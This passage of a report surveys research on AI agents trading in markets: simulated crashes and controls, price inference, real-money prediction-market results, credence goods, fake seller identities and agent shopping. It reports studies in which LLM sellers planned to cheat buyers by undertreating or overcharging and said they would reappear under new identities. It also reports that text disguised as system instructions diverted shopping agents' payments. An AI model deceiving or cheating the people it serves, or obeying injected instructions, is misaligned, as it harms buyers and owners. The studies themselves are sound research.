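A sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, chosen to match the 2010 crash, lowered the price by 9.2% with no agents present, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 23.7% with 800. The same sale lowered the price by 10.8% with 400 Gemini agents, while Luna agents made no difference. A slower sale of 120,000 shares lowered the price by 2.6% without agents and 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

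The 2010-sized fall deepened to 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, because they sold again before other buyers had time to correct the price. Spreading out their decision times reduced the fall to 13.3%, and mixing the three models reduced it to 12.8%.

Wang and Saxena tested three kinds of control. The first copies the US exchange rule that keeps a large stock's price within 5% of its average over the last five minutes, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds. The second blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute, without waiting for the language model. The third caps each agent at 300 shares and stops it trading once it has lost 3%. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

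| Control | Slower sale | 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause removed about half of the damage the agents added to the larger crash but none of what they added to the smaller one. The average that sets the 5% band falls along with the price, so a slow enough decline never reaches the edge of the band. Real pauses have the same weakness, and none of the 148 French crashes triggered the exchange's price limits.

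The effect of a loss limit depends on its design. When Wang and Saxena replaced the rule that stopped a losing agent from trading with a common stop-loss order, which sells the position at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of sales pushed other agents past their limits. Adding the order freeze didn't help in the 2010-sized crash, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

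Even without a shock, the freeze halted trading among 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times an hour, because their own purchases and sales moved the price enough to trigger it. Together with the position and loss limits, the freeze cut the agents' trading by more than half.

These controls probably look better in the simulation than they would in a real market. The simulation's other traders always know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying below that price, which pulls it back toward $100. The order freeze reproduces the no-agent result almost by definition, since an agent that can't trade can't affect the price. The outside sale still lowers the price by 9.2%.

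The agents in this simulation are also takers, and freezing them removes sellers. If an owner applied the same rule to an AI market maker, a sharp price fall would remove its bid while others kept trading, leaving sellers with even fewer bids. Many firms using the same threshold would remove their bids together. An exchange-wide pause avoids this because it stops buyers and sellers at once. In 2010 the E-mini's five-second pause let traders place and change orders before an auction set the new price.

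## Whether AI agents can read information from prices

An agent with no special knowledge can protect itself from informed traders by refusing to trade, or by working out from their trades what they probably know. Working this out takes more reasoning than it seems to. In Milgrom and Stokey's betting example, a trader who reasoned one step further still made losing bets.

### Three traders with three clues

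Suppose a contract pays £1 if a company's sales were good in all three countries where it operates. Sales in each country are equally likely to be good or bad. Three traders each know the figure for a different country, and all three figures are good. They trade in turn, and each moves the price to its estimate of the probability that the contract pays.

The first trader knows that its own figure is good, and the other two are both good a quarter of the time, so it sets the price at 25 pence. It would have set the price at zero if its figure were bad, so the others can tell that the figure is good. The second trader adds its own good figure and moves the price to 50 pence. The third trader also has a good figure. It can tell from the price that the other two are good, so it moves the price to £1. If it had looked only at its own figure, it would have valued the contract at 25 pence and sold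 it for 50 pence when it was worth £1.

In a harder version, each trader knows the figures for the other two countries but not its own, and the contract pays only if exactly two figures are good. All three figures are good again, so the contract pays nothing.

The first trader sees two good figures. Its own is equally likely to be good or bad, so it sets the price at 50 pence. It would have chosen zero only if it had seen two bad figures, so everyone learns that the second and third figures aren't both bad. The second trader also sees two good figures and leaves the price at 50 pence.

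The third trader now has to work out what the second would have done if the third figure were bad. The second would have known from the first trader's price that the second figure must then be good, making exactly two good figures, and would have moved the price to £1. The price stayed the same, so the third figure is good and the contract is worthless. The third trader can draw this conclusion only by reasoning about what the second trader learned from the first.

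### Testing language models on the problem

Galanis used four problems of this kind in the 1,772 experimental markets mentioned earlier. The agents traded with the logarithmic market scoring rule, Hanson's formula for quoting prices automatically. An agent that moves the price from p to r earns 100 × ln(r/p) pounds if the contract pays and 100 × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. An agent that cares only about its current trade expects to earn the most by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability that the contract pays.

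In the first example, the third trader earns £69 by moving the price from 50 pence to nearly £1, but loses £69 if it ignores the other traders and moves the price to 25 pence. A confident mistake can lose far more, such as £391 for moving the price from 50 to 99 pence on a contract that pays nothing.

| Problem | When the contract pays | Correct price after each of the first three trades | Median final price of the correct outcome |
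|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two good figures | 0.75, 1, 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | Three good figures, but the third is bad | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | Three good figures | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two good figures, and each trader sees the other two | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

In theory, all four should end at the right price. The economist Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that rational traders reach that price in any market where they can't all think the same price is right while the answer is still uncertain.

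Galanis ran the first markets in January 2026 with eight models, ranging from the small open model gemma3:4b to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models formed twelve teams of three, and in eight of the teams all three agents were copies of the same model. The software showed each agent how far possible orders would move the price, so arithmetic was probably not the main obstacle.

The typical market solved the easy and medium problems, where most traders need at most one inference about another trader. In the very hard problem, it finished at 50 pence, a price that gave no information about the answer. Even this result may overstate how well the agents read prices, because each trader in that problem would estimate 50% from the two figures it can see, so a team that ignored every trade would also finish at 50 pence.

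In the very hard problem, 30.3% of markets ended with prices within 10 pence of the wrong answer. Less able teams' prices drifted to about 75 pence in both the hard and very hard problems, although the contract paid £1 in the hard problem and nothing in the very hard one. Their apparent success in the hard problem therefore looks like luck.

People tend to stop at a similar depth. Galanis cites Kneeland's estimate that 93% of people in laboratory games act rationally themselves, but only 44% reason to a third level about other players and 22% to a fourth.

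The very hard problem is a disguised version of a famous puzzle in which three girls each try to work out the colour of their own hat from what the others announce. The models described that puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but judging by their comments, none of them recognised it while trading.

### What stronger models changed

In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table compares the share of these markets that ended within 10 pence of the right answer with the share for January's four most capable teams.

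| Problem | January's four ablest teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The newer models clearly outperform the January teams on the easier problems. On the very hard problem, 10.4% of their markets ended near the wrong answer, about a third of the rate for all the January teams, but 66.0% ended near 50 pence, up from 37.6%. Someone relying on these prices would be misled less often but would not learn the answer any more often.

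### Which traders made money

If every January market had reached the right price, the average agent would have earned £25 at the expense of whoever funded the formula. Instead, the average agent lost £46.

Later traders should do better because they have more trades to learn from. Galanis estimates that the first trader lost about £58, the second lost about £100 despite having an extra clue, and the third gained about £20. The gap between the second and third traders is only marginally significant when the analysis allows for the same teams playing many markets.

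The models' scores on a general index of ability ran from 7 to 46. Each extra point was associated with £14 more profit for the agent, and each extra point in its group's average with £11 less. By these estimates, an agent that switches to a model 10 points better gains about £104, after allowing for its effect on the average. The other two agents lose about £37 each, so roughly 70% of its gain comes from them. These estimates are rough because they come from a straight line fitted to eight models. Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest score, was the only model to make a profit overall.

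### Agents that keep secrets but don't plan

The three clues together always give the answer, so agents that shared them honestly could have solved every problem immediately. Galanis let the agents post public comments in half of the settings, but accuracy didn't measurably improve. Neither the length of the market (three, six or nine rounds) nor a prompt to maximise profit over the whole market instead of on the current trade made a difference.

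Theory predicts all of these results for rational traders who reach the right price anyway. The agents often didn't reach it, so their prices had plenty of room to improve. Galanis calculates that the experiment could have detected fairly small effects from comments and longer markets, but might have missed a modest effect from the prompt.

The comments help explain why talking didn't work. Each agent also wrote a private justification that it could read later. These averaged 84 words, compared with 40 for the public comments. People also write less in public than in their notes, so the difference in length is weak evidence of secrecy. Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed, withheld or misstated the agent's clue. Agents were most secretive in round 1 and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9.

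The agents weren't planning around their own last trade, although an agent loses nothing by revealing its clue after that trade. In a nine-round market, the first trader's last turn is round 7 and the second's is round 8, and neither became noticeably franker then. The third trader became franker in round 6, although it would trade again in round 9. The agents seem to have been reacting to rounds at which a market might end, but rounds 3, 6 and 9 were always the third trader's turns, so its position could also explain the pattern.

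An agent that can't plan would probably also struggle to hide a large order. The informed trader in Kyle's model doubles its profit by buying gradually through the day, which requires holding back now to benefit later trades. An owner could leave the timing of the trades to a simple scheduling program.

Galanis then told agents in 1,728 new markets what the first markets had shown, including that public comments hadn't affected accuracy. Prices in these markets were no more accurate, and the agents became more secretive in their comments. The analysis of comments covers only the January models, so it doesn't show whether stronger models plan better.

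### Reading prices on a real exchange

Galanis's agents knew exactly how the clues were distributed, and everyone in the market traded only on those clues. On a real exchange, a buyer may be someone with inside information, an optimist, or another agent running the same model.

The same price can also correspond to different chances of winning. In the Polymarket Bitcoin contracts that Zang and colleagues studied, a side priced at about 29 cents won roughly 7% of the time when the market was trending and 37% when the price kept changing direction. The average win rate across both kinds of market was within about four percentage points of the price. An agent could profit from the difference only if it could tell which kind of market it was in before the contract settled.

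Prices are also harder to read when an event has many possible outcomes. Buying YES on every outcome guarantees a dollar, but Zang and colleagues found that it costs more than a dollar. Their estimates imply that the total is about 10 cents higher with ten outcomes than with two. Nearly all of this increase came from wider gaps between the middle price and the ask. An agent that treats asking prices as probabilities will therefore tend to overestimate how likely outcomes are.

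### Six models on two exchanges

The six language models that Zhang and colleagues at Arcada Labs ran with real money faced all of this. The table gives more detail on the losses reported earlier.

| Model | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions that won | Kalshi return | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
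| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | No trades |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accurate first predictions mattered most. Five of the six models fit this conclusion, but GLM-4.7 lost the least money despite winning less than a third of its settled positions. This is possible because a contract that costs 20 cents needs to win only a fifth of the time to break even.

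Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi were in weather markets, so the results mostly measure how well a model with web search can out-forecast people betting on the temperature, some of whom may well use specialist forecasts. The results are much weaker evidence about markets where careful reading might help.

The models made 2,916 trades on Kalshi and 481 on Polymarket, where they traded for half as long. They lost about $4.90 a trade on Kalshi and $1.40 on Polymarket, so making fewer trades explains only part of their smaller total loss on Polymarket.

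The models also sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, and these early exits usually did worse than holding. With a typical spread of 2 to 5 cents, an agent that buys at 50 cents and then decides to sell can often get only 48. The models could not avoid this cost because the system accepted only orders that filled immediately, which made them takers on every trade.

Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% by February 6. Five days later it lost 9% in under six hours, as several related positions settled against it. Limiting each market to 15% of the account didn't prevent this, because several markets can depend on the same weather.

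### An agent that traded too much

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026 and let three programs trade in them. One was a language-model agent running GPT-4.1 nano, which made a decision every five minutes. Another bought and sold at random. The third used a standard rule called Bollinger Bands, which buys when the price falls unusually far below its recent average and sells when it rises unusually far above. Each program started with $1,000 per event.

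The language model lost $110.62 on 2,077 contracts, or 5.3 cents per contract, and the random trader lost $5.13 on 83, or 6.2 cents per contract. The language model lost more in total because it traded 25 times as many contracts, although it was prompted to be conservative and to trade only with a clear edge.

The simple rule made $66.68, mainly by leaving orders in the book instead of accepting other traders' prices. In this simulation, Kalshi's fee at a price of 50 cents was 1.75 cents a contract for takers and 0.44 cents for makers. Nearly all of the rule's profit came from one volatile Bitcoin event, so it might easily have lost money in another week. GPT-4.1 nano is a small, old model, so its result is weak evidence of how often current agents would trade.

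### Good forecasts and bad bets

An agent that forecasts better than the market can lose money, even before fees. Suppose ten contracts each cost 50 cents. The agent correctly forecasts a 90% chance for one. It forecasts 55% for each of the other nine, but their true chance is 45%. Measured against the true chances, the agent's average squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, is about half the market's. If it buys one of each contract, it expects to gain 40 cents on the first and lose 5 cents on each of the others, for a net loss of 5 cents.

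Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that one way of sizing bets avoids this problem. For squared error, the rule is to bet in proportion to the gap between the forecast and the price. In the example, the first gap is eight times as large as each of the others, so the agent buys eight of the first contract and one of each of the rest. With the same forecasts, it then expects to make $2.75.

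The rule guarantees an expected profit when the forecasts are more accurate than the prices and trading costs are small enough. Gu and colleagues also show that, apart from trivial variations, no other rule gives the same guarantee. They note that on one leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades, every agent lost money, although several had forecast more accurately than the market.

An agent can also make money while forecasting worse than the market. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is priced at 50 cents, the event's true chance is 60%, and the agent's forecast is 90%. The forecast is further from the truth than the price is, but the agent buys and gains 10 cents per contract on average. Profit is therefore a poor test of forecasting skill, particularly over a few weeks.

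### Automated accounts on Polymarket

Forecasting skill and trading skill also differ in real trading records. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a 2026 paper by Joshua Della Vedova that analysed 222 million trades. Automated traders picked the right side 49.9% of the time and made $133 million, while retail traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money.

Traders don't profit from being right more often if the price already reflects the likely outcome. A trader who buys at 85 cents has to be right 85% of the time to break even. Retail traders tended to buy about three days before the contract settled, when prices had already moved. Automated traders bought more than eight days before, and this timing accounted for about 70% of their advantage over retail traders. The rest came from better order placement, such as collecting the spread as makers.

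Della Vedova attributes the profits to execution rather than information, but the two can be hard to tell apart. An account that buys at 50 cents before the price moves to 85 may have been patient, or it may have worked out why the price would move. In support of execution, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues found in 588 million Polymarket trades that winners tended to be makers and losers takers. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, and the trading of the biggest winners didn't look like insider trading. But Futurism's *Crowd Control* describes a study in which only 3.14% of users predicted better than chance, and they captured over 30% of the profits, which suggests that some winners do forecast well.

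Automation alone isn't enough to profit. According to a Bloomberg analysis described in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, about 5% of accounts looked like bots and generated 75% of the volume. Together they made $131 million, but most of it went to 823 accounts. Losses among other accounts have continued, and more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the US midterm elections in November, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

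These figures describe automated accounts, many of which probably run simple market-making programs with no language model. Labels are also unreliable, since *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that, among over 1,900 cryptocurrency projects described as AI, most of the investment agents didn't trade autonomously. The language models on Kalshi resembled the losing traders on Polymarket more than the bots there, because they always accepted posted prices.

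### Evidence from newer models

Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models for three days in March with simulated money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on five trades, while Claude Opus 4.6 roughly broke even and GLM-5 lost 4.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades there but gained 6.0% on Polymarket, where Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days is too short to rank them. The simulation also filled every order, whereas the models trading live often found nobody willing to trade at their price.

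Gu and colleagues got more encouraging results when they ran a forecasting agent on Kalshi for a month with real money and their own rule for sizing bets. The agent made a profit after spreads and fees. One of the researchers works at Kalshi, and a month is a short test. But the result suggests the losses of early 2026 came partly from how the agents turned forecasts into orders, which an owner can fix without a better model.

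A better betting rule doesn't solve the separate problem of inferring what other traders know. Galanis's experiments only cover models up to April 2026, so they don't show whether later ones can solve the very hard problem. They also don't test an agent that has to make such inferences in an order book, where it can post its own prices and some other traders know nothing.

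## Sellers who know the quality and buyers who do not

One share in a company is the same as any other, so a trader who buys one only risks paying too much. Someone who buys a used car or a legal summary also risks getting a bad one, and the seller often knows it is bad when the buyer doesn't. AI agents now shop for goods and services as well as trading securities, and in markets for goods and services the seller is usually better informed.

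### How good products leave a market

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how hidden quality can stop good products from selling. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

Suppose a town has equal numbers of used cars of four qualities, worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000 to their owners. Buyers value every car at 25% more than its owner does, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they will pay only what the average car on sale is worth to them.

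| Cars on sale, by worth to owner | Average worth to buyers | Owners who withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 | $6,250 | Those with $8,000 cars |
| $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 | $5,000 | Those with $6,000 cars |
| $2,000, $4,000 | $3,750 | Those with $4,000 cars |
| $2,000 | $2,500 | None |

Only the worst cars sell, even if nobody lies. Selling one car of each quality would have created gains of $5,000, but the market creates $500.

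A securities market closes because uninformed traders leave, whereas this market collapses because the owners of the best goods leave. Large enough gains from trade prevent both outcomes. If buyers valued each car at 60% more than its owner did, the average car would be worth $8,000 to them and every car would sell.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize and credited the winners with transforming how economists think about markets.

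### Services that buyers cannot judge

The buyer of a used car usually discovers its quality within a few months, but buyers of some goods and services never learn the quality of what they bought. A mechanic may replace a gearbox when tightening a bolt would have been enough, and the driver learns only that the car now works. Economists call such purchases credence goods, because the buyer has to take the seller's word for what was needed. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with clothes, which buyers can inspect beforehand, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Medical, legal and financial services are often credence goods.

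Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, built a market with four sellers and four buyers, all copies of GPT-5.1. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. A small treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. Each seller posts a price for each treatment. Each buyer then picks a seller or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

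A seller can cheat by giving the small treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the big treatment for a small problem (overtreatment), or charging for the big treatment after giving the small one (overcharging). Erlei and Meub compared a market without rules to one with verification, where sellers must charge for the treatment they gave, and one with liability, where they must solve the problem.

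In theory, sellers without rules always give the small treatment and charge the higher price. Buyers expect this, so they value a visit at 5, and competition pushes the price down to 3. Under verification, a seller gives whichever treatment has the larger profit margin. A seller who charges 3 and 7 earns a margin of 1 on either treatment, so has no reason to cheat and attracts every buyer. Under liability, competition brings the higher price down to 5. Either rule should raise the total gain from each visit from 3 to 6.

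GPT-5.1 sellers given no goal, or told to maximise their own payoff, planned to cheat whenever the rules allowed it. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about the two sides' total payoff, were mostly honest with buyers.

When agents met only once and without rules, buyers avoided every group of sellers except those maximising the total payoff, who charged so little that they lost money. Under liability, every buyer traded, but sellers without a stated goal charged about 8 for both treatments, so buyers kept only 2 of the 6 units of gain.

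Verification failed because the buyers looked at prices and ignored margins. Sellers without a stated goal charged about 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, which left margins of 2 and 1. Since the small treatment earned them more, they would always give it. A buyer could therefore expect to gain only 1, less than by staying out, but every buyer still bought. Galanis's trading agents similarly often failed to work out what another trader's behaviour implied.

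### Compared with people

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets and compared them with Dulleck and colleagues' experiment on 936 people. The table covers the markets in which sellers competed and buyers could not recognise them from one round to the next.

| Sellers | Buyers who traded, no rules | Buyers who traded, verification | Big problems undertreated, no rules | Big problems undertreated, verification |
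|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 88% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% | 89% | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 100% | 100% | 6% | 3% |

GPT-5.1 cheated almost always or almost never, depending on one sentence in its instructions, while people cheated often but not always. In the selfish markets, prices fell over the first few rounds until most buyers entered, and sellers kept undertreating them. Without rules, buyers paid an average of 4.66 to sellers with no stated goal, compared with 5.35 in the human market. They also concentrated on the cheapest offer, so each active seller served about three buyers, compared with one and a half among people.

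Erlei and Meub report that the market without rules was 47% efficient with GPT-5.1 sellers given no goal and 13% efficient with people. Efficiency is the share of possible gains that was achieved, measured from what everyone would earn by staying out. The gap is misleading because human sellers received 1.6 for staying out and GPT-5.1 sellers received nothing, so the two scores have different baselines. Total income per buyer-seller pair was nearly the same, at 3.65 for GPT-5.1 and 3.57 for people, out of a possible 6.

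Chance also affected the incomes. Sellers maximising their own payoff undertreated every big problem, whether or not buyers could recognise them from earlier rounds. Yet the market earned about 15 a round when buyers couldn't recognise sellers and under 10 when they could. Because these sellers always gave the small treatment, they solved only small problems. The incomes therefore imply that 69% of the buyers who traded had small problems in the markets without recognition and 47% in the markets with it, although the design called for half. Recognition probably didn't reduce income, and the figures for trade and cheating are better evidence than those for efficiency.

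### Ratings and false identities

Ratings are the usual protection when a buyer can judge quality after the purchase. They depend on a seller keeping the same name, but software can easily create new names. Computer scientists call one party posing as many a Sybil attack.

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated such an attack in a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers. Its cars were always in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but it advertised them as better. It also varied the writing style so that the listings looked unrelated. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time and rated each car they bought. When one of the deceiver's identities fell below a 30% approval rate, the deceiver replaced it with a new one that started at 80%.

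Buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 avoided most of the fakes. The deceiver took less than 5% of sales revenue with three false identities and 10% to 17% with nine. But buyers also refused more offers, which cut purchases from about ten a round to six. Much of the harm was therefore lost sales for honest sellers.

Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the ratings of the false identities fell to between 40% and 50%, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues then gave Gemini buyers a prompt that listed normal prices for each condition and warned that some sellers lie. With six false identities, the prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

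They also used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a buyer. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, even though the number of false identities grew from three to about seven during training. It still bought from the deceiver 11% of the time, and it bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time. A buyer that refused every offer would have a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate overstates how useful the training was.

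The deceiver in Agent Bazaar is designed to lie, so the experiment tests buyers but doesn't show whether sellers would choose to lie. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave sellers that choice in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, where ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds at fixed prices.

| Product | Cost to make | Price | Worth to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
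| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

A seller earns $4 on an honest sale of a high-quality product and $6 on a low-quality product advertised as high-quality, which loses the buyer $4. With only ratings to protect buyers, about 13% of sales in an average run were fakes (46 of 357). The researchers also asked sellers about their plans before they acted. Every seller said it intended to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it, and 63% said they planned to return under a new identity. These answers are weaker evidence than the sales, because asking about cheating can suggest the idea. The instructions also told sellers to maximise profit and allowed them to advertise any quality they liked.

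Ratings didn't affect sales in this market because buyers had enough money to buy every product on sale and did so. A seller could make $54 a round by selling nine fakes, or $16 by selling four genuine high-quality products. GPT-4o was therefore far more honest than its incentives required, and the experiment can't show whether ratings that did affect sales would have kept sellers honest.

Lei and colleagues also calculate that careful buyers would refuse every product advertised as high quality, since the seller gains by lying about quality, and buy only those advertised as low quality. Sellers would then sell low-quality goods, as Akerlof predicted, and make $9 a round.

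### Buyers that take the first offer

Competition rewards a good seller only if buyers compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models compare offers in a market simulated at Microsoft. Agents for 100 customers searched among 300 businesses, such as restaurants, then messaged the ones they chose and received offers. A purchase satisfied a customer only if it included every requested item and feature, such as outdoor seating.

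All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some settings. GPT-4.1 spread its choices most, but it still took the first offer from contractors 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The order of the search results had much less effect on the stronger models.

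Taking the first offer can harm customers when some offers are worse than others. When the agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that messaging many unsuitable businesses makes it more likely that a poor offer arrives first.

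If buyers behave this way, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its product or cutting its price. Businesses would then race to answer first, much as traders race on stock exchanges, though there the fastest trader at least gets a better price.

Some sellers in the simulation also made false claims, such as fake awards, invented reviews or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models paid more to the dishonest sellers, and text disguised as system instructions could divert all of their payments. All of these models are more than a year old. Neither the buyers nor the sellers learned from one purchase to the next, so a seller that exploited the buyers' habit of accepting the first offer never lost customers for it.

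When the search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. This suggests that a good search tool can make up for much of the agents' weakness at comparing options.

### When the product is an AI agent

Agents also hire other agents. An agent reviewing a contract might find another in a public directory and pay it to summarise a clause. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that the standard listing formats for such agents describe how to call a service but not how often its answers are right. A reliable service and an unreliable one can therefore publish the same listing. The reliable one costs more to build but earns no higher price, so providers have little reason to build it.

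Errors also build up when agents hire each other in chains. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, the final answer is right only 61% of the time.

A weak point in Mittal's argument is that an agent may be wrong about its own ability, whereas Akerlof's car owners know what they are selling. A provider that has never tested its service can't conceal what it doesn't know, and ordering it to be honest wouldn't help the customer until someone had measured the quality.

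A customer can do this by setting tasks whose answers it already knows. In Mittal's simulation, reliable agents are right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. At those rates, 66% of the reliable agents and only 5% of the unreliable ones would get five test tasks in a row right. If half the agents in the directory were reliable, 93% of those that passed all five would be reliable.

The simulation uses made-up reliability figures and no language models, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it. In the version with no testing, providers stop paying for quality within a few rounds. Quality recovers when faking a good result costs a provider more than it gains from being mistaken for a better provider.

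People who choose among AI systems face the same problem. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people made 30 decisions each, such as judging whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could rely on themselves or pick one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. The researchers assumed that people alone would make the right decision about 55% of the time.

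Some participants saw nothing about the systems, and some saw an accuracy label. A third of the lemons had high accuracy scores but did poorly on the actual task, much as a model can do well on a benchmark and badly at work. With six lemons, a system picked at random would be right 45% of the time, less often than a participant deciding alone. A system picked from those with high scores would be right 65% of the time.

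The labels didn't change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. Participants could earn up to 300 coins for each set of ten decisions. Those with labels earned 36 more than those without when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was smaller because three of the four systems with high scores were lemons. It was only 8 coins, which could have been chance.

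Another group faced nine lemons but also saw a data-quality rating that identified the good system with certainty. They still made 42% of the decisions themselves, which cost them an average of 147 coins, almost a fifth of what they would have earned by always using the good system. All the buyers were human, so it is unknown whether AI buyers would do the same. The experiment also fixed the price and the share of lemons, so good systems could not leave the market as good cars do in Akerlof's model.

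### Liability, verification, ratings and disclosure

Liability has the strongest support. With it, every buyer entered the one-off GPT-5.1 markets, and Dulleck and colleagues found it crucial among people too. But in both experiments the rules prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. In practice, a buyer has to notice the failure and prove it in court, which is hardest for the services that buyers can't judge.

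A deposit is a cheaper way to enforce a promise when quality becomes clear after the sale. In another version of their market, Lei and colleagues let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which a cheated buyer could collect by paying $1 for a check. A seller of a fake earns $6 if the buyer doesn't check and loses $2 if the buyer does. Honest sellers earn more when buyers collect the deposit on more than a quarter of fakes.

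With deposits available, fakes fell from 13% of sales to 3%. Average seller profit per run rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' gains rose from $776 to $1,485. The incentives don't fully explain this improvement. Buyers bought everything with or without a deposit, so a seller interested only in profit would have sold fakes without a deposit. When Lei and colleagues told sellers that a price war was under way, fakes were about as common with deposits as without them.

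Verification reduced cheating among people in the competitive markets that Erlei and Meub compared, but it barely affected GPT-5.1. Dulleck and colleagues call the effect of verification across their whole experiment minor at best. Verification depends on buyers working out which treatment is more profitable for the seller. An owner could add that calculation to a buying agent as ordinary code, if the agent had a good estimate of the sellers' costs.

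Ratings had little influence in the human experiment. In the GPT-5.1 markets, they slightly reduced some kinds of cheating but increased overtreatment. Each GPT-5.1 buyer could remember only its own purchases, though, and ratings that every buyer can see should deter cheating more. Agent Bazaar's ratings were public, but a new identity started with a rating of 80%. A lower starting rating would give deceivers less reason to change names, but would also make it harder for honest newcomers to find their first customers.

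Voluntary disclosure can reverse Akerlof's unravelling if sellers can prove quality cheaply. The owner of an $8,000 car shows an inspection report and sells for up to $10,000. Buyers then know that any car without a report is worse than that one, so the owner of a $6,000 car shows a report too, and this continues down to the worst car. Lecture notes from MIT call this the full disclosure principle and describe it as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle.

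The argument requires reports that buyers can trust and understand, and the lemons with high accuracy scores show how a true but incomplete report can mislead. Reports on AI agents also go out of date faster than reports on cars, because a provider can replace the model behind a service overnight without changing the listing. Mittal proposes that test results expire after a set time, or immediately if the model changes. A customer who can't see which model is running would have to keep some test tasks in reserve and repeat them to detect a change.

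## Weaker models in negotiated deals

Suppose a seller will accept anything over $40 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay up to $80. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they split the $40 gain. If the buyer's agent pays $75, it may have known less than the seller's agent, perhaps not realising that similar bicycles sell for $55. Or it may have known just as much and bargained badly, by making too high a first offer or giving in too soon. Better information would fix the first problem but not the second. Because the price alone doesn't show the cause, the best evidence comes from experiments that vary either an agent's information or its ability while holding the other fixed.

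### The same facts, a different model

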